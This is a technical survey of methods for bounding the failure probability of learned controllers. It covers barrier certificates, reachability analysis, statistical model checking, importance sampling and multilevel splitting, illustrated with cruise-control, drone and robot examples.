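The result guarantees, with 98% confidence, that the compressor and the model have at least a 90% probability of staying within 0.7 of each other for five steps. The safe region is a square with sides of length 1, so when the model is at the centre, the compressor could be within 0.7 of it and still be outside the square. The published coefficients also do not appear to produce the 90%. With them, S₀ is 16 and S stays below about 16.02 throughout the square, where squared distances reach almost 2, so α can be at most about 8. The formula then gives a bound of about 4 on the probability of drifting apart, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

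### Gaussian processes and smoothness

*Gaussian process regression* learns a function from examples, such as the next speed of a car as a function of its state and action. It predicts the value at a new point from nearby data, with a margin of error that widens with distance from the data. An analyst can turn these margins into the intervals of an interval MDP. The analyst can learn only the physics and add the known controller afterwards, so the controller's abrupt decisions need not complicate the learning.

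The margins are valid only under assumptions that the analyst cannot confirm from the data. The analyst chooses a *kernel*, a formula for how similar the function's values are at two points, and assumes a limit on how rough the true function can be. If the function is rougher than assumed, the margins are too narrow. Samari and colleagues say that the gap between a learned model and the true system is difficult to quantify, and that this limits such methods mainly to linear systems and certain classes of nonlinear ones.

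The amount of data needed depends on how far each data point's influence reaches. If that influence fades over a tenth of the range of every variable, covering a state space with n variables takes on the order of 10ⁿ points, as a grid would. A function that hardly changes in most directions needs far fewer. Computation also limits how many points can be used, because the standard exact method builds a table that compares every data point with every other. For 100,000 points, the table has 10 billion entries and takes up 80 gigabytes. The running time grows with the cube of the number of points.

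Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, work out how smoothness can offset dimension. They study systems with unknown random disturbances, such as a drone in turbulent wind, and use the margin-of-error formula of Gaussian process regression to decide which control plan to try next. They run each plan Q times, estimate the distribution of the state by kernel density estimation, and predict the results of untried plans from similar ones. Their guarantee for N plans needs, apart from constants and logarithms,

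Q ≥ N^((2ν + n) / (2ν − n))

runs of each plan. Here ν measures smoothness, roughly as the number of derivatives that the distributions have, and it must be greater than n/2. For 1,000 plans and six state variables, Q is about 10²¹ if ν is 4, a billion if ν is 6, and 100,000 if ν is 12. The growth with dimension is mild only if the smoothness grows along with it. Systems with abrupt changes, such as a robot's foot striking the ground, may not be that smooth, and Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave these to future work.

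They tested the method on an object that moves in a plane through a zone of strong disturbances. The method tried 1,000 plans in under 32 minutes, judging the safety of each from 200 simulated runs. When it could try any plan, its predicted safety probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.0023 over 1,000 test predictions. When it could try only plans with at most a 10% predicted chance of being unsafe at any moment, the error was 0.70, because it had gathered little data about plans outside its safe set. Collecting data safely therefore leaves the model weakest on the plans that a safety analyst most wants to know about.

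The predicted safety level is the lowest chance of being safe at any single moment, so it is also not a failure probability as defined earlier. A system that is unsafe with probability 0.1 at each of several moments can have a much higher chance of being unsafe at least once.

### Learning the states as well

A neural network can learn how to group the states, so that nobody has to choose cells or principal components in advance. The groups are called *latent states*, and the finite model of the transitions between them is a latent MDP. (Generative world models also learn a compressed state, but mainly to produce new runs.) In *Controller Synthesis from Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) train the grouping, the transition probabilities and the controller together. Their test case is an agent that has to cross a building of many rooms while avoiding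 moving adversaries. The agent's state includes a map of every room, which makes the state space far too large to divide into a grid.

The guarantee is *probably approximately correct*, meaning that it holds up to a stated error with a stated confidence. It depends on the *transition loss*, which compares the true and modelled probabilities of the next latent state. The loss is the largest difference between the two for any group of latent states, averaged over the situations that the controller meets. If the loss is L, the true and the modelled value of the controller differ on average by at most

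γL / (1 − γ)

The value is the chance of reaching the goal safely, discounted so that success after i steps counts as γⁱ, where γ is slightly below 1.

Estimating an upper limit on the loss to within an error e, with confidence 1 − d, takes ln(1/d)/(2e²) transitions. For an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, that is 14,979, whatever the number of state variables. The theorem assumes that the transitions come from the controller's long-run behaviour, that the system keeps returning to a reset state, and that no latent state mixes safe and unsafe states. These transitions only check a finished model. Training the networks takes additional data, and no theorem in the paper gives an upper limit on how much training is needed to reduce the loss.

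In the experiments, the measured losses for the four directions of travel were 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.78. With γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies the loss by 99, so even the lowest loss gives a limit of about 48 on a difference that cannot exceed 1. Delgrange and colleagues call their bounds "quite conservative". A useful limit of 0.05 would require a loss of about 0.0005.

Part of the reason is how they estimate the loss. They average the probabilities the model gave to the next latent states that occurred, and subtract the average from 1. If the next latent state depends on a fair coin toss, a perfect model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, so the estimated loss is 0.5 although the true loss is zero. With adversaries that move at random, the measured losses may come largely from this effect, which collecting more transitions would not reduce.

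Direct comparisons suggest that the model was also inaccurate. For nine rooms, 11 adversaries and an agent with three lives, it predicted a discounted value of 0.434, but the measured value was 0.010. With a single life, the predicted value of 0.138 was closer to the measured value of 0.075.

The sample size can be independent of the dimension because the loss is an average over the states the controller visits. If the model is completely wrong about a dangerous situation that occurs in one of every 10,000 steps, the error adds at most 0.0001 to the loss. That is far too little to detect with 14,979 transitions, which would include the situation only once or twice.

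## Can one certificate function replace the table of transition probabilities?

An analyst who knows the equations of motion and the noise distribution can bound the failure probability without a table. The usual tool is a *certificate function*, which gives each state a number that roughly measures its danger. If the number starts low and rises little on average, the system is unlikely to become unsafe. Storing one function takes little memory in any dimension, but finding a suitable function and checking it at every state still tends to require computation that grows exponentially with the dimension.

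### How a barrier certificate bounds the failure probability

For systems with random noise, the standard certificate is a *stochastic barrier function*. Mathiesen (2026), in *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems*, defines it as a function B that meets four conditions:

1. B is never negative.
2. B is at least 1 at every unsafe state.
3. B is at most g at every possible start state.
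4. From any safe state, the expected value of B one step later is at most c above its present value.

The probability of failure within T steps is then at most g + cT.

The proof uses the recursion for F(s, k), the chance of failure within k steps from state s, to show that F(s, k) is at most B(s) + ck. With no steps left, F is 1 at unsafe states and 0 at safe ones, and B is at least as large in both cases. If the bound holds for k steps, it also holds for k + 1. From a safe state, the risk over k + 1 steps is the average of the k-step risks from the possible next states. That average is at most the expected next value of B plus ck, which by condition 4 is at most B(s) + c + ck. At an unsafe state, the bound holds because B is at least 1. Since B is at most g at the start, the chance of failure within T steps is at most g + cT.

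If c is zero, B is a *supermartingale* along safe states: its expected next value never exceeds its current value. The bound is then g for any horizon. Gaussian noise usually rules out a useful certificate of this kind because it eventually pushes nearly every system out of its safe region.

For example, suppose a controller corrects half of any error in the gap between two cars at each step, and noise adds a new error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. An error of x metres becomes 0.5x plus noise. The error starts within 1 metre, and failure means that it reaches 10 metres in either direction. Take B = (x/10)², so that g is 0.01. The expected next value of x² is 0.25x² + 1, so B rises on average by (1 − 0.75x²)/100. This is largest at x = 0, which makes c 0.01. Higher powers of x/10 give better bounds:

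| Certificate | g | c | Bound for 10 steps | Bound for 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x/10)² | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 5.01 |
| (x/10)⁴ | 0.0001 | 0.00036 | 0.0037 | 0.18 |
| (x/10)⁶ | 0.000001 | 0.000034 | 0.00034 | 0.017 |

The true chance of failure within 500 steps is below 10⁻¹⁴. The bounds are so loose because c is the largest expected rise at any safe state, and the formula adds c at every step. For the first certificate, that state is x = 0, where the car is on target and any noise moves it away.

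Even the best certificate can give a loose bound. In the three-state chain from the first section, the lowest bound for three steps comes from assigning 0 to Safe, 0.18 to Near and 1 to Failed. Then c is 0.018 and the bound is 0.055, while the true probability of failure is 0.038. Over 50 steps, the best bound is 0.91 and the true probability is about 0.60.

### Polynomial certificates

To find B by computer, an analyst can assume it is a polynomial of some degree d and search for its coefficients. Each condition then requires some polynomial to be non-negative over a region, which is hard to check directly. *Sum-of-squares optimisation* looks for coefficients that make these polynomials sums of squares, which can't be negative. For instance, x² − 4x + 5 is never negative because it equals (x − 2)² + 1. The search is a convex problem over matrices, and the sums of squares in a solution prove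 that the conditions hold.

A polynomial of degree d in n variables has binomial(n + d, d) coefficients:

| Variables | Degree 4 | Degree 8 | Degree 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 45 | 91 |
| 6 | 210 | 3,003 | 18,564 |
| 12 | 1,820 | 125,970 | 2.7 million |

For a fixed degree, this growth is polynomial. Going from 12 to 24 variables at degree 4 multiplies the number of coefficients by 11, whereas a grid with ten intervals per variable would grow by a factor of 10¹².

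The matrices in the search take more memory than the certificate's coefficients. Condition 4 requires substituting the equations of motion into B. If the equations are linear, a degree-4 certificate in 12 variables stays at degree 4, and the main matrix has 91 rows. If they are cubic, the degree rises to 12, and the main matrix has 18,564 rows and takes 2.8 gigabytes. A standard solver also keeps a square table with one row for each of the degree-12 polynomial's 2.7 million coefficients, which takes 58 terabytes.

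Nobody knows in advance what degree of polynomial a certificate will need. Mathiesen found that degree 12 or more was typically necessary even for small systems. For a two-variable system with cubic equations, the guaranteed safety probability was at least 0 with degree 4, 0.23 with degree 8 and 0.68 with degree 13. At degree 15 the computation failed. For a three-variable car model whose equations contain sines and cosines, the computation ran out of memory without finding any certificate.

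A failed search doesn't show that a system is unsafe. The degree may be too low, or a valid certificate may exist whose conditions are true but can't be written as sums of squares. The degree-4 search gave no guarantee for the cubic system, but Mathiesen later used a neural certificate to prove that the system stays safe with probability at least 0.99. For cases where no ordinary certificate exists, Samari and colleagues describe a relaxation called *k-inductive* certificates. These may rise by a limited amount for up to k − 1 steps, as long as there is no net rise over any k steps. They suit systems that swing outwards before they settle, but checking them requires following the motion for k steps, which raises the degree further if the equations are nonlinear.

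A neural controller is not a polynomial either, so it has to be replaced by something simpler before the search can start. One way is to divide the states into cells and put linear upper and lower bounds on the network in each. Mathiesen applied this to a network that had learned the motion of a pendulum together with its neural controller. With 480 cells and degree 4, the method took about three minutes and guaranteed a probability of at least 0.999 of staying safe for ten steps. However, the pendulum has only two variables, and the method needs cells, as the table of transition probabilities does.

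### Neural certificates

A neural network can take more complicated shapes than a polynomial of low degree, and training one is practical in many dimensions. But training only pushes the network towards the conditions at sampled states, and the proof needs them everywhere. Mathiesen therefore trains a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons and then checks it as follows:

1. The program divides the states and the possible noise values into boxes.
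2. In each box, it computes linear bounds on the certificate, both at the present state and after one step of motion.
3. It weights the bounds for the noise boxes by their probabilities and adds them up, which bounds the expected next value.
4. It splits boxes where the bounds are too loose and discards those that can't affect the result.

Without the fourth step, splitting, the same bounds guaranteed a safety probability of 0 for all three test systems on fixed grids of about 100,000 boxes. With splitting, the guarantees were 0.99997 for a linear system, 0.99 for the cubic one and 0.87 for the car. Training and checking took a few hours for each system, and none had more than three variables. Mathiesen calls the growth in the number of boxes the "curse of partitioning".

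A neural controller could be included as extra layers in the same calculation, but only if its actions change continuously with the state, which excludes a network that switches abruptly between braking and accelerating. For the same reason, Mathiesen could not use neural certificates for a wheeled robot and a drone with switching controllers.

Other kinds of check have similar limits. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) says that the computation needed to check a certificate on a uniform grid is O(t⁻ⁿ), where t is the grid spacing and n is the number of state variables, and puts the practical limit at six to eight variables. A solver can replace the grid by searching for a state that violates one of the certificate's conditions. Training then continues with that state included, and the two steps alternate until the solver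 finds no more violations. The review puts the usual limit of this loop at 12 variables, and the time for one search can grow exponentially with the width of the network.

The same review reports neural certificates for benchmark tasks with 50 to 100 variables, which is the limit of what researchers have trained and tried out. Complete checks stop at around 12 variables, so the larger certificates presumably rely on sampled states or additional assumptions.

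All of these checks use the noise distribution. If that distribution is unknown, samples can replace it, as Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) show in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*. The guarantee then holds only with a stated confidence.

### One value per cell

If the check already divides the states into cells, the certificate can have one constant value in each cell. Mathiesen proves that as the cells shrink, the bound from the best such certificate approaches the best bound that any certificate can give. A piecewise constant certificate can also jump at the edge of an obstacle, while polynomials approximate such jumps poorly. In a two-variable test with two small obstacles, a polynomial of degree 30 guaranteed a safety probability of only 0.075 over ten steps, while constant values on a grid guaranteed 0.93.

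However, this version still requires the table, because checking condition 4 requires lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving from each cell to every other. These bounds are the entries of an interval MDP. Solving that interval MDP directly with the recursion never gives a looser bound than the certificate does on the same cells, by the same argument that proved the bound g + cT.

Mathiesen tested the method on linear models of a drone over ten steps. The polynomial searches in the table ran on the same computer, which had 128 gigabytes of memory.

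| Drone model | Cells | Guaranteed safety probability | Time to find the certificate | Best polynomial guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 variables | 46,656 | 0.91 | 2.7 h | 0.90 |
| 6 variables, with obstacles | 46,656 | 0.90 | 2.7 h | 0 |
| 8 variables | 128,000 | 0.56 | 10.9 h | 0 |

For the eight-variable drone, simulation suggested a safety probability of about 0.95. The grid averaged between four and five intervals per variable, so its bounds were coarse. The horizon was also very short. In the six-variable model, each step lasts 0.01 seconds, so the guarantee covers a tenth of a second.

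Unlike a single failure probability, the certificate can be used to limit a controller's actions. For each cell, Mathiesen's program removes the ranges of actions that raise B the most, until g + cT falls below a chosen limit. The bound then holds for any controller that uses only the remaining actions, without any analysis of its network. In a test with two state variables and 100 steps, this left 40% to 50% of the actions and kept the failure probability below 0.01. The computation took 1 to 1.5 hours. The equations of motion came from Gaussian process regression, so the bound depends on that method's assumptions.

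### The worst case instead of a probability

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* replaces probabilities with the worst case. The analyst gives each disturbance a fixed range and computes the states from which the system can stay safe under any disturbances within those ranges. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) sets out the simplest version, without disturbances. A function ℓ(x) gives the safety margin of state x, which is positive if the state is safe and zero or negative otherwise. The *value function* V(x, t) is the lowest margin between time t and the horizon, starting from x, under the best possible control. If V is positive, some sequence of actions keeps the system safe until the horizon, and otherwise failure is unavoidable.

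A car that drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If the margin is the distance to the wall and the horizon is long enough, V is 10 at a distance of 50 metres and −10 at 30 metres, where no controller can prevent a crash. To analyse a particular learned controller, the analyst uses its actions instead of the best ones. The analysis models disturbances as an opponent that always makes the most harmful choice.

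A worst-case result can also give a bound on the failure probability. Suppose a controller is safe as long as every gust of wind stays within some range, and each gust does so with probability 0.9999. The chance that at least one of 500 gusts leaves the range, and therefore the failure probability, is at most 0.05. The range has to be finite because Gaussian noise has no largest value, so the worst case over all its values is always failure.

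The classical method computes V on a grid, working backwards from the horizon, where V equals ℓ. At each earlier step, it sets V at each point to the smaller of the margin there and the best value reachable a moment later. This requires storing one number per grid point, far less than a table with an entry for every pair of cells. But with 100 points per variable, five variables take 80 gigabytes and six take 8 terabytes, so grids become impractical at about five or six variables. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) likewise describes grid solvers as accurate but limited to relatively few dimensions.

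### Neural solvers for 13 and 40 variables

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2021, stores V in a neural network. As *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains, the network's formula makes V equal to ℓ at the horizon automatically. Training then reduces the amount by which the network violates the equation for V at random states, beginning near the horizon and slowly extending to earlier times. According to *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), the cost depends mainly on how complicated V is, and much less on the number of variables. (Reinforcement learning can estimate similar values from runs, without the equations of motion.)

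Lee and colleagues compared their method, Contract2Reach, which trains a separate network for each moment in time, with DeepReach and two of its successors. They tested the methods on a drone with 13 variables and an artificial system with 40, in which one "publisher" variable is linked to 39 "subscribers". They started runs from a million random states and counted how often a state that the network labelled safe led to failure under the network's own controller. For the 40-variable system, they also compared the learned boundary of the safe region with the correct one on 100 two-dimensional slices.

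| Method | Wrongly labelled safe, 13 variables | Wrongly labelled safe, 40 variables | Slices with the wrong number of boundary curves, 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 3.7% | 6.6% | 58% |
| DeepReach with model predictive control | 0.14% | 0.25% | 72% |
| Steer2Reach | 0.20% | 2.5% | 62% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.24% | 3.0% | 27% |

The second method, which adds training examples from simulated look-ahead planning, has the fewest wrong labels in both systems but the most wrong slices. Both can be true because a wide region can fill very little of a high-dimensional space. In a 40-dimensional cube, a region that spans half the range of ten variables and the full range of the other 30 fills less than 0.1% of the volume. A network could be wrong throughout that region and still label nearly all random states correctly. The slices could be compared only because the 40-variable system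 is simple enough to have a nearly exact solution. The 13-variable drone has no such solution, so nobody knows how well the networks place its boundary.

Lee and colleagues do prove an error bound for their method. For one moment in time, the error of the resulting controller's value is eventually at most

(ε + 2βδ) / (1 − β)²

Here δ is the largest error the network makes in fitting its training targets, ε is the largest loss from choosing imperfect actions, and β lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the step sizes. With β = 0.5 the bound is 4(ε + δ). But δ is the largest error over all states, and training reveals errors only at the sampled ones. *ConDR* (2026), a deliberately conservative variant of DeepReach, has the same gap because its guarantee holds for the exact solution of its equation, which the network only approximates.

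Some researchers check the finished network instead. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) builds on a statistical approach and a formal one. The statistical approach tests random states to bound, with a stated confidence, the share of the supposedly safe region that is actually unsafe. It works in any number of dimensions, but the unsafe share may be concentrated in one place, as in the cube. The formal approach, which includes a 2025 method called CARe, is meant to bound the network's error at every state, so it requires the same kind of check that limits neural certificates to about 12 variables.

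## How many simulated runs does it take to estimate the chance of failure?

Statistical model checking estimates the chance of failure by counting failures in simulated runs, and needs neither a table of transition probabilities nor a certificate. By the Hoeffding bound, 738 runs in total are enough to estimate that chance to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whereas learning a model by counting transitions takes at least 738 visits to every cell.

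The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the state dimension, because each run gives a single yes or no, and the error in the average depends only on the failure probability and the number of runs. The dimension does affect how long each run takes. If the equations of motion are linear, for example, doubling the number of variables roughly quadruples the work per step, whereas it squares the number of cells in a grid. The simulator's level of detail often affects the run time more than the dimension does. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,000 runs in tests of a commercial self-driving truck took 26 hours, or 47 seconds each. At that speed, 738 runs take just under ten hours.

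A program for statistical model checking stores only the current state and the count of failures, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of states, and it can divide the runs among any number of processors. A fixed horizon also determines when each run ends. Without one, a run that hasn't failed yet might still fail later. Mohagheghi and Salehi (2026), in *Learning Methods for Statistical Model Checking of DTMC*, note that the standard way to recognise states from which the event can no longer happen requires building the whole model, which simulation was supposed to avoid. They train decision trees to recognise these states instead. The trees are right in 99% of cases for most of their test models, but each mistake ends a run too early or too late.

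### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Often the analyst only wants to know whether a controller meets a limit. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, checks the evidence after every run and stops once it is strong enough. Suppose a failure probability of 0.05 is acceptable, 0.15 is not, and the analyst tolerates a 5% chance of error in either direction. The test keeps a score that starts at zero:

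1. A failed run adds ln(0.15/0.05), or 1.10, to the score.
2. A safe run subtracts ln(0.95/0.85), or 0.111.
3. If the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, the test stops and rejects the controller.
4. If it falls to −2.94, the test stops and accepts the controller.

The score is the logarithm of how many times more probable the observed results are if the failure probability is 0.15 than if it is 0.05. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 90 runs to achieve the same two error rates. The table shows the average number of runs the sequential test needs, using Wald's approximation for the three middle rows.

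| True failure probability | Average number of runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27 |
| 0.05 | 52 |
| 0.09 | 71 |
| 0.15 | 38 |
| 1 | 3 |

The saving is largest for controllers that are clearly good or clearly bad. If the true failure probability is between 0.05 and 0.15, either verdict is possible, and a single test can take more than 90 runs. The saving also shrinks when the limits are small. A test that accepts a controller at a failure probability of 0.0001 and rejects it at 0.001 needs at least 3,270 runs, even if none of them fails.

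### Simulating a neural network in an uncertain environment

In 2020, a group at Saarland University applied statistical model checking to neural controllers and called the method *deep statistical model checking*. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022), the extended version of that work, starts from an MDP of the environment. Whenever the MDP offers a choice of actions, the simulator passes the current state to the network and takes the action it returns. The simulator runs the network without analysing it, so the network's size affects only the time per step.

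Gros and colleagues used Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game, as their test problem. A car moves on a grid from a start line to a goal line, and at each step it can change its speed by one unit in each direction. To imitate a slippery road, the change fails with probability 0.2. Networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons learned to drive by trial and error. For every grid cell, the researchers estimated the probability that a car starting there at rest would crash, to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

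The resulting maps revealed faults that did not show up in the training statistics. On one track, another 20,000 rounds of training slightly raised the average reward, but the chance of reaching the goal fell below 0.25 in an area near the start. A network trained only from the start line learned one route around a ring-shaped track and could not drive the other. In a stress test with a failure rate of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the network matched the best possible controller only near the goal. Gros and colleagues were able to make this comparison because a conventional model checker could solve the MDP at its original size.

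Dividing each grid cell into up to 25 smaller ones increased the MDP to almost 150 million states but barely changed the number of runs per start cell. The time per start cell grew in proportion to the size of the map, mainly because the car needs more steps to cross a finer grid. The quality of the network had a larger effect on the number of runs. Networks that nearly always crash or nearly always succeed need fewer runs because their results vary little. Estimating the crash probability to within 0.01 takes about 9,600 runs when the probability is 0.5, but only 1,800 when it is 0.05.

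The scalability study used 158,377 hours of processing, or 18 years on one processor. Much of this came from repeating the estimate for every start cell. The number of runs needed to map the risk therefore grows with dimension, even though the number needed for a single estimate does not. The largest track has about 25,000 cells, and the study covered only cars that start at rest. With 20 possible speeds in each direction, there would be 400 times as many start states. The experiments also refined the same four variables (two for position and two for speed) and never added more, so only the formula supports the claim that adding variables requires no more runs per estimate.

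Later work used these estimates to decide where a network needs more training and to build visual tools for inspecting controllers. The MoGym toolbox combined training and checking in one program. Two members of the group, Hermanns and Hoffmann, also worked on the predicate abstraction method described earlier.

### When the environment has a choice

If a model allows the lead driver to hold speed or brake, without giving a probability for either, a simulator needs a rule to pick one in every run. Many tools pick at random with equal probabilities. In the three-state chain from the first section, random choices by the lead driver give a 0.067 probability of failure within three steps of starting in Safe, compared with 0.095 in the worst case. The gap can be much larger. If an accident requires ten particular choices in a row, each between two options, random choices produce it in about one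 run in 1,000, while a driver who always makes those choices produces it every time.

*Lightweight strategy sampling* tries many rules instead of one. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, describe how it avoids storing a table of choices:

1. The program draws a random 32-bit number, which identifies one rule (a "strategy").
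2. When a run reaches a state with k options, the program joins this number to a description of the state and feeds the result into a hash function, which scrambles it into another number.
3. The remainder after dividing that number by k determines which option the run takes.
4. The same identifier always gives the same choice in the same state, so the program can simulate one strategy many times and estimate its result.

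Testing more strategies requires more runs of each, because every additional estimate adds another chance of error. For all 1,000 estimates to be within 0.05 of their true values at once with 95% confidence, the Hoeffding bound requires 2,120 runs per strategy, or 2.12 million in total. The program also has to simulate the worst strategy again with new runs, since the one that looks worst among 1,000 probably failed more often in its first runs than it would on average. D'Argenio and colleagues use new runs for their final estimates for this reason.

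If some sampled strategy makes the car crash with probability at least 0.4, then the worst-case failure probability is at least 0.4, with the stated confidence. But a finite sample gives no upper limit on the worst case, because it may miss a more dangerous strategy. A driver with two options in each of 100 situations has about 10³⁰ strategies, and 32-bit numbers can identify only 4.3 billion of them. D'Argenio and colleagues add that knowing how likely the sample is to include an optimal strategy would amount to nearly solving the original problem.

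The method's accuracy varies widely. D'Argenio and colleagues sampled fewer than 10,000 strategies per experiment to look for the best trade-offs between several goals. On a treasure-hunting problem with 26 million states, which an exact model checker had not solved after an hour, sampling took at most 28 seconds and its results were off from the optimum by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1. On a problem about carrying breakable bottles, with 41 million states, sampling was just as fast, but its results were off by a factor of 44 to 117.

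### Rare failures

An error of 0.05 is far too large for a system that should fail at most once in a million runs. If the failure probability is p, the chance that N runs all end safely is (1 − p)ᴺ. This chance drops to 5% when N is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or about 3/p for small p. So about 3/p runs without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below p. If one run fails, about 4.7/p runs are needed.

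This rule needs 2,995 safe runs to rule out a failure probability of 0.001, while the Hoeffding bound needs 1.8 million runs to estimate the probability to within 0.001. The Hoeffding bound needs more runs because it has to hold for every failure probability, including 0.5, where the results vary most.

Estimating a small failure probability p takes more runs than ruling it out. With N runs, the standard error of the estimate, relative to p, is about 1/√(Np), so a relative error of 10% requires about 100/p runs, enough to produce about 100 failures.

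| Failure probability | Safe runs needed to rule it out | Runs for a 10% standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 100 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 100 billion |

At 50 seconds per run, 3 billion runs of the cruise controller amount to 4,750 years of simulated driving, which is more than most simulators can feasibly run.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, set it out for systems that receive random disturbances, such as gusts or sensor errors, at every time step:

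1. The analyst chooses a *proposal*, a second probability distribution in which dangerous disturbances are more frequent.
2. The simulator draws the disturbances from the proposal.
3. For each step, the program divides the probability of the disturbance under the real distribution by its probability under the proposal. The product of these ratios over all steps is the run's weight.
4. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by N.

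Suppose a drone crashes whenever it meets a gust that occurs in one flight in 1,000. If the simulator produces the gust in half of the flights, each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. About half of the flights crash, so the estimated chance of a crash is about 0.001, which matches the true rate. With 1,000 weighted flights, the standard error is 3% of the estimate. Plain simulation needs about a million flights to be as precise.

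The best proposal distribution samples only failing runs, in proportion to their real probability, but building it would require knowing where all the failures are. Delecki and colleagues train a neural network to approximate it one step at a time. The network takes the current state and outputs the average and spread of the next disturbance, so it doesn't have to learn a distribution over whole runs.

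*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to learned robot controllers. One controller was a network that takes 48 numbers as input and adjusts the 12 joints of a simulated four-legged robot on bumpy ground. A second network ranked 10,000 possible bumps and dips by risk, and the simulator chose the risky ones more often. The estimated failure probability was 0.00036, so plain simulation would take about 2,800 runs per failure. In a comparison over 119,920 weighted runs, an improved controller succeeded 681 times where the original had failed. The original therefore failed at least 681 times, about 16 times the 43 or so failures expected in plain simulation. The gain in precision also depends on how much the weights vary.

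He and colleagues also tested a physical robot arm that puts a banana on a plate, where each trial takes real time. From 50 weighted trials, they estimated that the original controller fails 11.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. About 140 plain trials would give an interval of that width, so each weighted trial was worth nearly three plain ones. But a few trials carried most of the total weight, so the effective sample size, a common measure of how even the weights are, was only 12.4.

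### How the dimension returns

A run's weight is the product of one factor per random input, and it quickly becomes extreme as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a run has 100 independent standard normal inputs, and the proposal raises the mean of each by 0.5. The average squared weight under the proposal is e^0.25, or about 1.28, for one input and e^25, or about 72 billion, for all 100. For the cruise controller's 500 steps, with one input per step, it would be e^125.

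Whether this matters depends on where the failures are. If the system fails when the 100 inputs add up to more than 50, the failure probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and the shift makes half of the runs fail. About 570 weighted runs then give a standard error of 10% of the failure probability, compared with 350 million plain runs for the same precision. If failure instead depends on some other input that the proposal does not shift, the same shift multiplies the number of runs needed by about 72 billion. Small samples will usually hide this problem because a typical weight is about 0.000004, although the average weight is 1, so a few thousand runs nearly always give an estimate that is far too low.

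Delecki and colleagues likewise say that the variance grows roughly exponentially with the dimension unless the proposal is well designed. The dimension here is the number of random inputs in a run, which increases with both the horizon and the size of the system.

When a system can fail in several ways, the proposal may also miss the less likely ones entirely, which can bias the estimate (*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, 2025). One protection is to draw a fixed share of the runs from the real distribution. If half of the runs come from it, for example, no weight can exceed 2. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach and proves an upper bound on the failure probability that holds for a finite number of runs.

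In a test on a simple car-following problem where the real brakes were weaker than the model assumed, ten times as many runs brought the bound about ten times closer to the true failure probability, while the gap for plain simulation shrank only by a factor of about three. However, at 95% confidence, the bound after N runs can't fall below 8.6/N even if no run fails, compared with 3/N for plain simulation without a failure. Certifying a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ would therefore take more runs with this method than with plain simulation.

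A sharper inequality would not remove this limit. If the proposal distribution misses a dangerous region, only the runs drawn from the real distribution can reach it, and they do so no faster than plain simulation. To certify with fewer than about 3/p runs that the chance of failure is below p, the analyst has to know something about where failures can occur.

### Multilevel splitting

Splitting replaces one rare event with a series of common ones. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026), which uses the method for a different purpose, traces it to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. For the cruise controller, it could work like this:

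1. The program simulates 1,000 runs and records the smallest gap between the cars in each.
2. It picks the gap that the closest 10% of the runs reached, and makes this the first level.
3. It discards the other 900 runs and replaces them with copies of the 100 that reached the level. Each copy continues from the moment it got there, with new random numbers.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with smaller and smaller gaps until the level is a collision.
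5. It multiplies the shares of runs that reached each level.

If six levels each have a probability of 0.1, their product is 10⁻⁶. In the ideal case, where the copies behave like independent runs, reaching a 10% standard error takes about 5,400 runs per level, or 32,000 in total. Plain simulation would need 100 million runs for the same accuracy. The method also doesn't need a proposal distribution or use weights that could become extreme.

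Real gains are smaller because copies of the same run resemble each other. *Subset simulation* is a similar method that makes small changes to a run's random inputs instead of restarting the run partway through. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) cautions that using too few samples per level can make its result badly wrong. *Multi-Level Multi-Fidelity Methods for Path Integral and Safe Control* (2025) tested subset simulation on a system with five state variables that all had to stay above zero, using the levels 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. On that system, subset simulation had larger errors than methods that combine many fast, coarse simulations with a few detailed ones.

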